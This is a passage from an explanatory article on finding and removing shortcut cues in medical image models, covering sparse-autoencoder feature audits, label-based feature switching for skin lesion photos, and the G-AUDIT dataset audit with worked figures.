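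The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the outputs of RAD-DINO, an image model for radiographs, and kept the 120 features that best separated the two groups of patients. A language model then examined what each feature highlighted and scored it from 0 to 10. In one version, they asked it whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and in the other, whether it marked a cue that was not itself evidence of a collapsed lung. They counted features that scored at least 8 as suspicious, which left 24 in the first version and 38 in the second. With the broader question, they also found features that marked monitor leads, printed text and the black padding at the edge of the image.

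The team used these features to find directions in the activation space, then retrained the final layer to be less sensitive to them. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% before this repair. Training on data with equal numbers of patients in all four combinations of disease and drain gave 56.0%, and several versions of the repair did at least as well. The medical knowledge missing from the labels apparently came from the language model.

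The comparison is imprecise because each group in the test set had only 25 patients. An accuracy of 56% corresponds to 14 of 25, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 75%. The search for suspicious features also depended on people more than it appears to. Nobody gave the language model drain labels, but the researchers used them to select the 600 radiographs for calculating the directions, so that drains were equally common in patients with and without the disease. They also chose the repair's settings by its worst-group accuracy on labelled patients. The broader question also mentioned medical equipment, which is a strong hint.

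A hospital whose model had a shortcut nobody suspected could do neither of these things. It could still run the autoencoder and have a language model sort the features, which would give a doctor a few dozen candidates to check instead of thousands. The second premise then applies to the language model, which has to recognise the cue in the highlighted images. It could realistically do this for drains, monitor leads and printed text, but the experiment gives no evidence that it could do so for traces of race or sex.

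### Switching off features with a few labels

*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, which Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues presented at a conference in April 2026, describes a simpler repair. A person labels a small number of images by whether they contain the shortcut. The method calculates the correlation between these labels and each feature of a sparse autoencoder, sets the most strongly correlated 1% of features to zero, and passes the reconstructed activations to the unchanged final layer.

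Suppose the first two of four labelled images contain the cue and the last two do not. A feature with activations of 3, 2, 0 and 0 has a correlation of 0.96 with the cue, so the method switches it off. A feature with activations of 2, 0, 2 and 0 has a correlation of 0 and stays on.

The medical test used skin photographs in which half of benign lesions had a coloured bandage beside them, compared with 0.5% of malignant ones. A model that treats the bandage as a sign of a harmless lesion will miss cancers that have one. With 25 labelled images from each combination of diagnosis and bandage, worst-group accuracy rose from 33.5% to 74.9% for a ResNet50 network, but only from 38.6% to 52.8% for AlexNet, an older design. With 200 images from each combination, retraining AlexNet's final layer worked better than switching off features (66.1% against 58.9%).

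The result was almost as good for ResNet50 when all the labelled images were benign (74.3%). This is useful because a clinic may have very few examples of cancers with the cue. It also means the method did not select features for their link with the diagnosis, since every labelled image had the same diagnosis.

This method can't find a shortcut nobody suspects, because someone has to know about the bandages and label them first. It does make a suspicion easy to act on, since 50 labelled images may be enough.

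### Auditing the data before training a model

Researchers can also get hypotheses from a dataset before training a model on it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, an audit developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It takes two measurements of every recorded attribute of the images, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph.

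Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis. It is the mutual information

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis Y, measured in bits, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. In the invented dataset of 200 patients, half have a collapsed lung, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Among the 85 patients with a drain, 80 have the disease, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.32 bits. Among the 115 without a drain, 20 have it, which leaves 0.67 bits. The weighted average is 0.52, so the drain's utility is 0.48 bits. (Drenkow and colleagues also adjust the figure for chance and for the number of categories.)

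Detectability is how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. A network that recognises only collapsed lungs could still guess quite well who has a drain, so when the disease affects the image, the audit trains separate networks on patients with and without the disease. Within each group, a network can't use the diagnosis to guess the attribute.

An attribute is a likely shortcut if both values are high. The team applied the audit to a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion photographs labelled benign or malignant.

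| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The highest risks, such as the original image size, were unrelated to the patients. Image size probably indicates the camera or the clinic. The team had resized all the images to the same dimensions before the audit, yet the networks could still predict the original size, so the images must contain other traces of their source. Few people would look for such traces in an attribution map. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but was unrelated to the diagnosis in these data, so using it would have done little to improve a model's predictions.

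Attributes with utility values of only about 0.05 could still harm a model's performance. To estimate how much, the researchers added an artificial cue that had a similar utility and was always detectable, trained models on the altered images, and tested them on images where the cue pointed to the wrong diagnosis. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a rough worst case for attributes such as year and image height, and real losses would usually be smaller.

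The audit can find shortcuts that people can barely see, but only among attributes that someone has recorded. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced the approach, reports that it reliably identified nearly imperceptible artefacts, using results from hundreds of trained models. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, one of the developers, describes a model that associates rulers and camera quality with cancer. The audit of the skin photographs could flag image size, which may reflect the camera, but not rulers, which had not been recorded. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that their method would have found the chest drain shortcut automatically, but it would have needed drain labels, which the original investigators had to create.

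A person who knows the clinic also has to decide whether a high-ranking attribute is a shortcut or a legitimate sign of disease. The audit examines only the data, so it can't show that a particular model relies on the attribute. To test this for the skin photographs, an auditor could pair malignant and benign images that have the same year and original size, and see whether the model's AUC falls. The hip fracture study did the same with scanners and departments.
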